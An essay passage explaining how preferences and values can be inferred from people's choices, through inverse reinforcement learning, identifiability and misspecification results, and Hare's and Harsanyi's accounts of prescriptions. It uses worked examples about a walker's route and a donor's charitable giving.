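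To find them, the algorithm proposes a reward function and works backwards from home to calculate the value of each action. It then works forwards to predict how often Omar will pass the house, and compares the prediction with the record. If he passed it more often than predicted, the algorithm raises f. In the table below, it raises f each time by twice the difference.

| Proposed f | Predicted share of evenings past the house | Shortfall from the recorded 73% |
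|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46 points |
| 0.92 | 48% | 25 points |
| 1.42 | 60% | 13 points |
| 1.67 | 66% | 7 points |

The proposals approach f = 2, which means that passing the house is worth eight minutes of walking to Omar. The fitted reward function predicts that if roadworks stretched the longer route to 20 minutes, he would still take it on 38% of evenings. An observer could not predict this from a record of his habits alone.

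The two methods can give different predictions when the route branches again. Suppose the longer route splits into two lanes after the friend's house, and all three ways home are worth the same to Omar. Bayesian IRL in its original form assumes that he values each turning as if he would make no errors later, so he goes direct half the time and takes each lane a quarter of the time. Under maximum entropy, routes of equal total reward are equally likely, so he takes each a third of the time. Rawat and Rust count this in favour of maximum entropy, because Bayesian IRL gives higher probability to paths with fewer branches. But if the two lanes are practically the same street, it's hard to believe that the second one makes him more likely to take the longer route.

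They also show that economists had already developed nearly the same mathematics. In 1987, Rust extended random utility to sequences of choices, assuming that the person always takes the best action but sees things the observer doesn't. For example, Omar may go straight home on some evenings because of rain that the observer doesn't know about. Bayesian IRL treats those evenings as errors, and much of the later machine-learning work treats them as a taste for varying one's behaviour. All three readings can lead to logit probabilities, but only the Bayesian IRL reading implies that Omar made choices he would regret.

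### From taxi routes to serial fiction

Ziebart's group first tried maximum entropy on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out routes. Later researchers replaced hand-picked features with neural networks and found ways to learn from observed steps without first modelling how each action leads to the next state. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

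A 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust describe, is closer to the economist's interest in what people want. The researchers inferred what readers of serial fiction get out of each episode, using the episode's text. A reader who pays for a dull episode may enjoy it or may expect the next one to be better, and the choice to read on doesn't distinguish the two. The researchers separated them by assuming that a reader who quits gets zero utility from then on. Under that assumption, they estimated that free access helps keen readers through weak episodes and can lead them to buy more later.

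Most of these methods assume that the person's policy stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and infers the rewards of someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. An observer who assumes a fixed policy could mistake her growing skill for a change in preferences.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

The estimate for Omar assumes that the observer knows his beliefs. If his friend has moved and nobody has told him, an observer can still infer from his route what he wants, but only by knowing what he believes. Hare's account of inferring principles from decisions had the same requirement.

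Economists usually infer what people want by assuming that their beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct. Sometimes they can instead assume what people want and infer their beliefs. A professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so Anderson and colleagues (2025), in another study from Rawat and Rust's survey, took the reward as known and inferred what servers believe about where to aim.

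When neither a person's wants nor their beliefs are known, the observer has to infer both at once. The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled how people do this when they interpret one another, in what is called *Bayesian theory of mind*. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it.

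Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of shoppers like Ben want anchovies, the rest want tuna, and 5% of each group pick up the wrong can. The probability that a shopper wants anchovies and picks them up is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the probability that he wants tuna but picks up anchovies by mistake is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. Since Ben picked up anchovies, the chance that he wanted them is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%. If we know he hates anchovies and lower the 10% to 1%, the chance drops to 16%, so he probably picked up the wrong can.

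### Inferring values from other values

People care about many things they never get a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx has never run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he values not having one there. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health.

He argues that a machine could do likewise, because people value many outcomes for the sake of others. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

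V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every other outcome x that o affects,

where r(o) is what o is worth in itself, and Impact(o, x) is the expected value with respect to x if o happens, minus the same thing if o doesn't happen. The probabilities are the person's own. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Say that she values having flu at −50 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss falls from 5 to 2, so being vaccinated is worth 3 to her even if it has no value in itself. If she believed she was immune, it would be worth nothing.

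An observer who sees Miriam get the vaccine can also work backwards, inferring that she values being vaccinated and, from this, that she values not having flu. De Font-Reaulx objects that inverse reinforcement learning may infer only the first of these values and treat vaccination as rewarding in itself. For Omar, this would mean treating f = 2 as a liking for a particular stretch of pavement. But if he goes that way because he has a one-in-five chance of chatting with his friend, and he values the chat at 10, he'll stop once he learns that his friend has moved.

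The criticism applies to observers who leave flu or the friend out of the model. A Markov decision process can assign the reward to the chat and derive the route's value from it, and de Font-Reaulx grants that reinforcement learning has the tools for this. His argument is conceptual and he doesn't test it with an experiment. Its weak part is inferring motives from choices, since Miriam might have had the injection to protect a grandparent or because her employer insisted. It is much safer to predict from her concern for health how she will respond to scorpions.

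### Learning a person's value system

If people value many things for the sake of a few others, an observer could try to measure those few separately and then estimate how much weight each person gives them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) do this in two stages in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They first learn a reward function for each value, such as comfort or safety, assuming that everyone in a society understands these values in roughly the same way. They then learn the weights a particular person puts on the values and call the resulting ranking the person's *value system*. Mara's formula has the same structure, with ln x and ln y as the reward functions and 1 − a and a as the weights.

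Their example is a choice between two drives. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. She takes the motorway, although it scores worse on efficiency. The weights depend on the units of the two scores, so "twice as important" means little unless those units are given.

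In the first stage, experts compare pairs of action sequences on one value at a time and say how much better one is than the other. A neural network learns a reward function that reproduces these answers, using the logit formula to turn a difference in reward into a degree of preference between 0 and 1. Watching someone who always does the safest thing wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show which of two rejected options was safer. The experts have to give degrees of preference because a ranking on each value doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. If they compare enough sequences, and every sequence is linked to every other by some chain of comparisons, the learned rewards for those sequences can differ from the true ones only by a constant.

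The second stage is maximum-entropy IRL with the reward functions held fixed. The algorithm starts with trial weights, predicts how often the person would take each action in each state, compares these predictions with what she does, and adjusts the weights.

The researchers tested the method on simulated people in two settings. In the first, firefighters in a burning high-rise trade off professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives no matter what). The algorithm received 10,000 comparisons for each value. Its reward functions ranked new pairs of sequences correctly at least 98% of the time, whatever the weights. For six firefighters with different value systems, it recovered every weight to within 0.002.

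The second setting was a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as the values. The algorithm reproduced the choices of all ten simulated drivers exactly, but it got several of their weights wrong. One driver's true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so different weights can lead to the same routes. The estimated weights still ranked 95% of random pairs of routes as the driver would. They are excellent for predicting where she will drive, but they would be a poor basis for telling her that she cares about sustainability, because her true weight on it is 0.

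Real people's weights would be harder to infer. The simulated people maximised a weighted sum by construction, and the algorithm learned the weights from their complete policies, whereas a real observer would have only a sample of what someone did. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) had tried a similar method on real data about one-off choices, but the group behind both papers had not yet tried one on real data about sequences of actions.

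A companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), presents an algorithm that groups people with similar weights. It learns the groups, each group's weights and the shared reward functions together. During learning, the simulated people repeatedly compare new sequences, which the algorithm generates by acting on its current estimates. With 15 firefighters who had five value systems, it usually found four groups, and the group weights matched 97% of each member's preferences on average, against 92% for an existing method. With 28 drivers and 14 value systems, it found four to six groups and matched 91%.

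A version that learned only from a fixed set of comparisons did nearly as well on the firefighters' preferences, at 91.5%. But simulated firefighters trained to maximise the rewards it had learned performed terribly, because the comparisons had covered too few of the situations that acting on those rewards would lead to.

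## What can choices alone not reveal?

More comparisons would have helped the simulated firefighters, but other mistakes can't be fixed with more data. Economists call the question of whether unlimited data could single out one utility function *identification*. Choices alone can fail to do so because different utility functions, or different combinations of belief and desire, may produce the same behaviour. The observer's choice model may also be false, in which case more data will only make the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

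### Different utilities, same choices

Under the logit rule, choices reveal only the product of b and the utility difference. Someone with b = 1 and a difference of 1 picks the better option 73% of the time, and so does someone with b = 2 and a difference of 0.5.

This is a problem when an observer compares utilities inferred at two dates. Suppose that a year later Omar takes the longer route past his friend's house on 88% of evenings and the shorter route on his other errand 88% of the time, both up from 73%. If b is still 1, each minute of walking now lowers his utility by 0.5 instead of 0.25, and passing the house adds 4 instead of 2, so he seems to care twice as much about both. But he may care as much as before and have become more careful. Passing the house is worth eight minutes of walking in either case, so the observer can trust that ratio.

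When behaviour unfolds in steps, the rewards themselves can move around without changing any choice. The best-known way of moving them is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Take any function F that gives a number to each state, and add βF(s′) − F(s) to the reward for each step from a state s to a state s′, where β is the discount factor. Over a walk through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

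(βF(s₁) − F(s₀)) + β(βF(s₂) − F(s₁)) + β²(βF(s₃) − F(s₂)) + …

The βF(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with a term in the second, the F(s₂) term in the second cancels with one in the third, and so on until only −F(s₀) is left. If the walk ends, we set F to 0 at the end. Every route from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount, so the best route stays the best and the logit probabilities don't change.

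Suppose Omar's friend lives halfway along the longer route, so that each half takes seven minutes and subtracts 1.75 from his utility. Reaching the house then gives him 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 and the rest of the walk gives him −1.75, for a total of −1.5. Now let F be 5 at the house and 0 everywhere else, again without discounting. Reaching the house now gives him 5.25 and the rest of the walk gives him −6.75. The total is still −1.5, so he still takes the longer route on 73% of evenings, even though he is now overjoyed to arrive at the house and miserable to leave it.

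Rewards can also move between the possible results of an action. If Omar has a one-in-five chance of meeting his friend when he walks past the house, the walk has the same average value whether he values the chat at 10 or values the walk itself at 2 regardless of whether they meet. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of shaping, this kind of redistribution, and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other.

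A later paper by the same researchers, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), shows that under the standard choice models this ambiguity is harmless as long as the inferred rewards are used in the environment where the choices were made. They are not guaranteed to work in a new environment. For example, the friend might start working from home, doubling the chance of a chat. Omar would then take the longer route on 95% of evenings if he values the chat, but still on 73% if he values the house itself.

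Shaping is less of a problem for prediction, because it cancels out on any street map as long as β stays the same. But it would make a direct comparison of rewards misleading. Subtracting one Omar's rewards from the other's at each step gives differences of 5, even though the two would always make the same choices. Measures of distance between reward functions therefore remove shaping first.

An observer can learn more from someone who makes mistakes than from someone who plans perfectly. If Omar planned perfectly and took the longer route every evening, any value of f above 1 would fit his choices. We can estimate f at 2 only because he went straight home on 27 evenings out of 100.

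### Beliefs and desires

In de Font-Reaulx's example, we used background knowledge to estimate how likely it was that Ben wanted the anchovies rather than mistook them for tuna. But his choice alone fits both explanations, and fifty more like it would too if he never opened a can. To tell the explanations apart, the observer needs a situation in which they predict different behavior. For example, the observer could tell Ben what is in the can and see whether he puts it back.

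Choices under risk have the same problem. Miriam's flu vaccination was worth 3 to her because she valued having flu at −50 and thought the vaccine cut her risk by 6 percentage points. It would be worth just as much to someone who valued flu at −100 and expected a cut of 3 points, or at −30 and expected a cut of 10. We can learn about the product of these two numbers from her decision, but we can't work out either number separately.

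Rival explanations of the same choice can even involve opposite desires. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and is going by the odds. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. In both cases, she acts rationally on her beliefs.

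In practice, we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, although Armstrong and Mindermann note that we already make many assumptions whenever we interpret other people. We could also find out by examining how she reasons, but only if we knew what her brain states represented.

Mara's gap depends on her beliefs too. Suppose she thinks her charity has only a 21% chance of doing any good. The weight on giving in her formula then counts for only 21% of its full value, and the share she gives is

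0.21a / (1 − a + 0.21a).

This equals 0.05 when a is about 0.20. So she may already have the weight she prescribes, and her doubts about the charity may explain the whole gap. But if "anyone in my position" means anyone with the same doubts, giving 20 requires a weight of about 0.54. The gap between her weights is then 0.34, more than twice the original 0.15. The observer has to decide which beliefs go with the prescription before comparing the weights.

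### One policy, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result concerns an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation (her policy) and what would happen as a result, which is everything that observation could provide. The observer must split the policy into a reward function and a *planner*, meaning whatever turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. A pair fits if the planner, given that reward function, produces the policy.

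Any reward function can be paired with a planner to fit Mara's choices, because one possible planner does what she does regardless of the rewards. The table lists some of the pairs that fit her first year, with R standing for whatever we would ordinarily say she wants.

| How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 for giving 5, and 0 for anything else |
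| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 for giving 5, and 0 for anything else |
| Gives 5 whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |
| Plans sensibly, with some ordinary human lapses | R |
| Does the reverse, treating every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a reward | −R |

Someone who wanted to help Mara would act very differently depending on which pair they believed. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how much damage a helper could do if they assume nothing about how Mara plans. Whatever the helper does, there is a reward function they can't rule out under which they do at least half the maximum possible damage.

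People usually choose between explanations of the same facts by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. A pair that fits can't be much simpler than the policy, because adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. The first three pairs in the table are barely more complex than the policy. For example, once the policy is written, the reward function in the first row needs only one more line, which returns 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for any other. So these pairs are among the simplest that fit.

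The sensible pair is probably longer, because it must contain information the policy lacks. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. A policy includes what each person would pay after seeing each number, but an account of what people want must also include how much of each payment was due to the number. This effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

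Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, supported partly by the fact that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one. They prove the earlier steps for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. (In a language designed to favor it, the sensible pair could be a single symbol.) Even if the conjecture is false, the last two rows of the table are still about equally simple, because reversing two signs adds almost nothing to a program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish Mara from someone who wants the opposite of everything she wants and always chooses what they want least.

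We can make the explanation "she wants whatever she does" give the same predictions about Mara as the sensible pair. We use the sensible pair to work out what she will do next, and then attach a reward of 1 to doing it.

### What might settle the matter

The observer can address this by assuming something about how people err. The logit rule assumes that Mara picks better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the reversed planner and the indifferent one. But the observer can't check this assumption against her choices, and such assumptions can change the result. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study by Buschena and Zilberman (2000) in which the same data supported rivals to expected utility when the researchers assumed equal noise in every choice, but gave no reason to abandon expected utility when they let the noise vary. Response times wouldn't expose a reversed planner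 either. If she also decided faster when the options were further apart in utility, a test based on response times would get all her preferences backwards.

The assumption may not have to be as strong as logit. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions and enough data will suffice. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and where she is being irrational. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these assumptions *normative*, which is slightly misleading, since "Mara tends to choose what she prefers" is a claim about Mara, and a very plausible one. The theorem shows that we need such a claim, but it gives us no reason to doubt it.

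Observing people in several environments helps with the earlier ambiguities. We can find out whether Omar values the chat or the house by varying the chance that he meets his friend. Skalse and Abate report that Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that combining environments can narrow down the reward function. But it can't distinguish the reversed planner from the sensible one, because both behave the same way in every environment. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows what Mara would do in all of them.

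We could also ask Mara what she wants. But her answers are behaviour too, and someone who got everything backwards might answer backwards, so we have to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind reasonably well. A study of prescriptions needs that assumption anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann are more worried that people's judgements about themselves are unstable. They cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky (1974) in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Even the order of the questions can change what people report about their own values.

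If the observer treats "I ought to give 20" as evidence that Mara really wants to give 20, they have to count her gift of 5 as a mistake, which assumes away the gap between what she chooses and what she prescribes. The observer can more safely ask what she believed about the charity and whether she remembered to give.

Finally, an observer could try to learn a person's errors. If we know what she wants in one setting, perhaps because we are paying her to win a game, we can see what mistakes she makes there and allow for similar ones elsewhere. Shah and colleagues tried learning people's errors from data in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, found serious practical difficulties. Another approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, is to start with a planner that is close to rational and adjust it until it fits the person's choices. These methods still assume either that a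 person makes the same kinds of mistake in different settings or that she is close to rational. The supermarket customers give us reason to doubt the first assumption, because their consistency in an experiment did not predict their consistency as shoppers.

### When the choice model is wrong

So the observer has to assume a choice model, and every available model is false in some respect. The important question is whether a small error in the model causes a small error in the inferred reward function or a large one.

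Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure errors in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the function ranks all policies correctly. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead, the standard choice models can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large. A wrong value of b, however, doesn't affect the ranking.

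Potential shaping explains why the discount factor matters so much. Suppose Omar is indifferent between his two routes and discounts each step by 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.95. One reward function that fits his behaviour under that assumption gives him 95 for reaching the house, −100 for the rest of the walk, and 0 for going straight home. With a discount factor of 0.95, the longer route is worth 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0, which correctly predicts indifference. With his actual discount factor, it is worth 95 − 0.90 × 100 = 5, so anyone using this reward function to choose for him would send him past the house every evening. Rewards of 950 and −1,000 would fit his behaviour equally well, but the error would be 50.

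A sensible observer would rule out a reward function that gives a man a reward of 950 for walking past a house. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is still among them. Their result limits what an observer can guarantee, but it doesn't estimate the typical error.

Their result about small errors in the record of behaviour also needs careful interpretation. They show that if the recorded policy is even slightly off, no choice model in which behaviour varies smoothly with rewards can guarantee an error below 1. Someone who picks A 51% of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who picks it 49% of the time, but the two people rank A and B in opposite orders. This counts as a complete reversal because the scale doesn't account for how weak their preferences are.

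Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also find that a tiny error in the choice model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward, but their example requires a person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions the observer happened to record. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

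expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence,

where the divergence measures how differently the person and the model distribute their choices, and c is a positive number that comes from the condition. The condition roughly requires that an action which becomes less attractive as some reward grows never becomes more attractive again as the reward grows further. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate better should never switch her to vanilla. The paper also gives a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

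The bound can be very loose. For errors in the discount factor, the paper shows that the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (size of the error) / ((1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)),

where β₁ and β₂ are the true and assumed factors. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.90 and 0.95, this comes to 40. Two people who take the longer route on 73% and 27% of evenings have a divergence of only about 0.46, so knowing that it is below 40 is no help.

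The experiments in the paper are more persuasive. In one set, simulated people crossed a grid toward a goal of unknown value, and some of them underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about later rewards. In another, ten real people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the observer tried to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. When Hong and colleagues gradually replaced a model of near-perfect piloting with a model of how these people really flew, the estimate steadily improved. A scientist working on a choice model doesn't have the correct model to blend in, so real progress may be less steady.

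The two groups disagree mainly because they let the observer consider different ranges of reward functions. In these experiments the reward function had one unknown number, such as the position of the pad, which ruled out shaping. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and they object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting one, which real data rarely provide. Mara's formula also has a single unknown, a, so her case is closer to the optimistic one if the formula is roughly right.

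The type of mistake a person makes also affects what an observer can infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) consider a short-sighted person who can see a nearby reward but not a larger one further away. She goes to the nearby one, and an observer who assumes the logit rule concludes that it is worth nearly as much as the larger one. An observer who knows how she is short-sighted can allow for it. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong choice model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

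### Mara's missing months

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Suppose Mara's 5 a month is an average. In the first year she gave 12 in each of five months and forgot to give in the other seven, for a total of 60. In the second year she gave 12 in each of eight months and forgot in the other four, for a total of 96, or 8 a month.

| | Forgetting read as preference | Forgetting read as error |
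|---|---|---|
| Weight on giving, first year | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Weight on giving, second year | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Prescribed weight | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gap in the first year | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Change between the years | 0.03 | 0 |

If she really did forget, 0.07 of the original gap of 0.15 came from the choice model. All of her apparent progress did too, since her memory improved and her preferences stayed the same. An observer with monthly records would at least suspect this after seeing months in which she gave nothing, because the logarithm in her formula makes giving nothing infinitely bad. Yearly totals would not show those months.

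Even the 12 Mara gives might partly reflect how she decides. Kaj Sotala's forum post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* summarises decision field theory, in which a person's attention moves between the possible consequences until one option has built up enough support. In this theory, people who decide quickly tend to stay with the status quo, so Mara may give 12 because she gave 12 last time.

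A reminder from her bank would help distinguish forgetting from reluctance. If she gives 12 whenever a reminder arrives, she was probably forgetting, unless the reminder also makes her feel guilty. If she ignores it, her revealed utility function should account for the months when she gives nothing. If she never forgets the rent but often forgets her charity, her forgetting may reflect her priorities. If so, it is unclear whether there is a true utility function behind the lapses.

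## How can an observer recover what a person prescribes?

We have used 0.20 as Mara's prescribed weight in every table so far because we took her at her word. But she made only one remark, about one sum of money. To fit a utility function to her prescriptions, the observer needs many more statements, about options as varied as those she chose between. The observer also needs to know what she commits herself to when she says "ought", and how far to believe her.

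### What an "ought" commits its speaker to

On Hare's strict view, someone who sincerely accepts an "ought" intends to act on it if she can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined a prescriptive statement as one that entails at least one imperative, with the help of purely factual statements if necessary. For example, "Anyone in my position ought to give 20" entails "let me give 20". Hare thought that some people who say "ought" and then don't try to act on it are using the word in a weakened sense, without its full prescriptive meaning.

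The weakened sense of "ought" can make survey answers hard to interpret. If Mara's church asks its members for a fifth of their income, she might say "one ought to give 20" only to report the rule, and she could add "but I don't agree with it" without contradicting herself.

A real prescription also applies to cases in which the speaker is the person affected. In Hare's example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B can decide to imprison A without committing himself to anything else. But if he says that he *ought* to, he accepts a principle under which C ought to imprison him. Hare thought the argument worked even if B owed nothing, because the principle would also apply to B if he were in A's situation.

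An observer can check an "ought" by swapping the roles and asking again. If the swap alone changes B's answer, he was only stating what he wanted. The check doesn't test whether a prescription is good. Hare described a "fanatic" who thinks debtors deserve a hard time and would accept prison himself if he were one. The fanatic passes the check, and the observer should record his prescription unchanged.

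Hare later argued for a stronger claim about role reversal, that anyone who fully imagines being each person affected, with that person's preferences, will prescribe whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. If he was right, we could calculate what a rational and well-informed Mara would prescribe without asking her.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, explains the argument with a teacher who prefers, with strength 4, to cycle to a meeting rather than drive. Two students are waiting for him and would rather he drove, with strengths of 3 and 2. Like Hare, Rabinowicz assumes for the sake of argument that such strengths can be compared. When the teacher imagines being the first student, he acquires a preference of strength 3 against cycling in that imagined situation, and when he imagines being the second, he acquires another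 of strength 2. Since 4 − 3 − 2 is negative, he concludes that he ought to drive.

His three preferences are about three different situations. He wants to cycle as things are, and he wants not to be kept waiting if he were one of the students. Cycling today satisfies the first preference without frustrating the others, so he has no conflict to settle by adding them up. A moral prescription must be the same for all three situations, but if he tests "cycle" against the imagined situations one at a time, it wins 4 to 3 and then 4 to 2, because the students' objections are never added together.

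The philosopher Ingmar Persson suggested a repair in which the teacher pretends not to know which of the three people he is and treats the possibilities as equally likely. Cycling then has an average value of −1/3, so he drives. Hare didn't adopt this, because he wanted moral reasoning to involve no pretence. Rabinowicz also doubts that imagining someone's preferences always makes us share them. I can know that I would want to cause pain if I were a sadist, and still not want my sadistic self to get his way.

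Role reversal therefore helps an observer to ask better questions, but it can't supply Mara's answers.

### Ethical preferences, informed preferences and rankings of rankings

The economist John Harsanyi drew a distinction close to the one between revealed and prescribed utility functions. A person has "subjective" preferences, which include whatever concern for others they have, and "ethical" preferences, which express only their impersonal attitudes. Harsanyi (1955) points out in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that someone can morally disapprove of an unequal distribution of income that benefits him and still prefer it, or even fight for it. Harsanyi thought this regrettable but perfectly conceivable, whereas Hare had to explain it away.

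Harsanyi also said what ethical preferences are. They are the preferences someone would have if he had an equal chance of being put in anyone's place, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. We can work out what this implies for Mara with a few assumptions. Suppose her whole gift, g, goes to one person who has no other money, and that the value of money to each of them is its logarithm. With an equal chance of being either person, she would want to maximise

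½ ln(100 − g) + ½ ln g,

which is highest when g is 50. If the other person already has 60, the second term becomes ½ ln(60 + g), and the best gift is 20. So her prescription of 20 could be exactly what Harsanyi's test requires or much less, depending on who receives the money.

I don't think the observer should replace Mara's 20 with 50 if the recipient has nothing. Mara would prescribe 50 if she accepted Harsanyi's theory of impartiality, but she may never have heard of it. The theory is also open to dispute. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, distinguishes two steps in it, first from being impartial to not knowing who you are, and then from not knowing to having an equal chance of being anyone. He finds neither step logically compelling and the second especially easy to criticise.

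Someone who accepts both steps may still give an answer that has little to do with morality. William Vickrey proposed an earlier version of the test in 1945, in which people choose between economies as if they were equally likely to end up with any of the incomes but would keep their own tastes. Suppose half the people in one economy have an income of 10 and the other half have 90, while everyone in a second economy has 40. For someone with a logarithmic utility function, the first economy is worth the same as a certain income of 30, so she chooses the second. Someone who doesn't mind risk values the first at 50 and chooses it. The two could care equally about the poor and differ only in how willing they are to take risks.

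Mongin doubts that a person who judges with her own tastes is detached enough to be impartial. In Harsanyi's version she takes on other people's tastes too, but then she must compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another. Mongin argues that Harsanyi gives no good reason to expect everyone to make these comparisons the same way.

Harsanyi drew a second distinction, between actual and informed preferences, that is easy to confuse with this one. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* defines a person's *informed preferences* as those they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it works best. He actually prefers B, but his informed preference is for medicine A, which would cure him.

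If Mara gives only 5 because she mistakenly doubts that her charity does any good, her informed preference could be to give about 20, the same as her prescription. But the two could easily differ, since someone could know everything about a charity, want to give it nothing, and still think she ought to give.

Observers should be careful about correcting what people say to match what they would say if they knew more. De Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, objects that Harsanyi's distinction reintroduces paternalism, because a policy-maker could choose the policy he favours and then decide that it satisfies people's "true" preferences. An observer could do the same with prescriptions. It would be better to record what Mara says, tell her the facts about the charity, and ask her again.

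Harsanyi gives each person two sets of preferences. The economist Amartya Sen suggested instead a ranking of preference rankings, in which a person can place any number of possible rankings from best to worst. Mara's evaluation function is a ranking of this kind. It puts a weight of 0.20 above both 0.05 and 0.60, but she hasn't said which of those two is worse, and an observer can't infer this from her prescription. One person who prescribes 20 might admire a man who gives away so much that he can't pay his rent, while another might think him worse than a miser.

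### Asking what one ought to choose

The most direct way to recover a prescribed utility function is to show Mara the same budgets she faced when choosing and ask how much a person in her position ought to give. The observer can test her answers for consistency with GARP and then fit a function to them, as with her choices.

Hare gave a good reason in 1950 to ask a person about specific cases rather than her general principles. He argued that it is harder to accept a general command such as "Never tell lies" than to decide against telling one particular lie. The command covers innumerable situations that nobody has described. Her answers about specific cases are still prescriptions, because a rule can be universal and very detailed, as in "Anyone with an income of 100, no debts and a rent of 40 ought to give 20".

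The budgets have to vary, for the same reason they did in the experiments on giving: Mara might have any of three rules in mind when she says 20.

| Situation | "Give a fifth of your income" | "Give 20" | "Make sure the charity gets 20" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Income of 200 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Income of 100, and a sponsor doubles each gift | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Only the first rule fits her formula if *a* stays at 0.20. Under the second, *a* would have to fall to 0.10 when her income doubled, and under the third, when the sponsor appeared. Three questions are enough to tell these rules apart, although real answers will be messier.

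The observer should also ask about options other than the best one. "Ought to give 20" often means "ought to give at least 20", but a function fitted only to the best gift scores every other gift as worse, including larger ones. With a = 0.20, Mara's formula assigns 4.10 to giving 20, 3.97 to giving 5 and 3.91 to giving 50. It therefore implies that a person who gives away half her income does worse than one who gives 5. Mara may well think the opposite, so the observer can ask her which of those two gifts would be worse.

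If her answers vary between occasions, the observer can fit the logit rule to them. Suppose Mara says on 88% of occasions that one ought to give 20 rather than 5, but when she has to choose, she gives 5 on 73% of occasions. The rule converts these into a difference of 2 in favour of 20 and a difference of 1 in favour of 5. We can't conclude that her prescription is twice as strong as her preference, because b may differ between judging and choosing. She might be more careful when answering a questionnaire.

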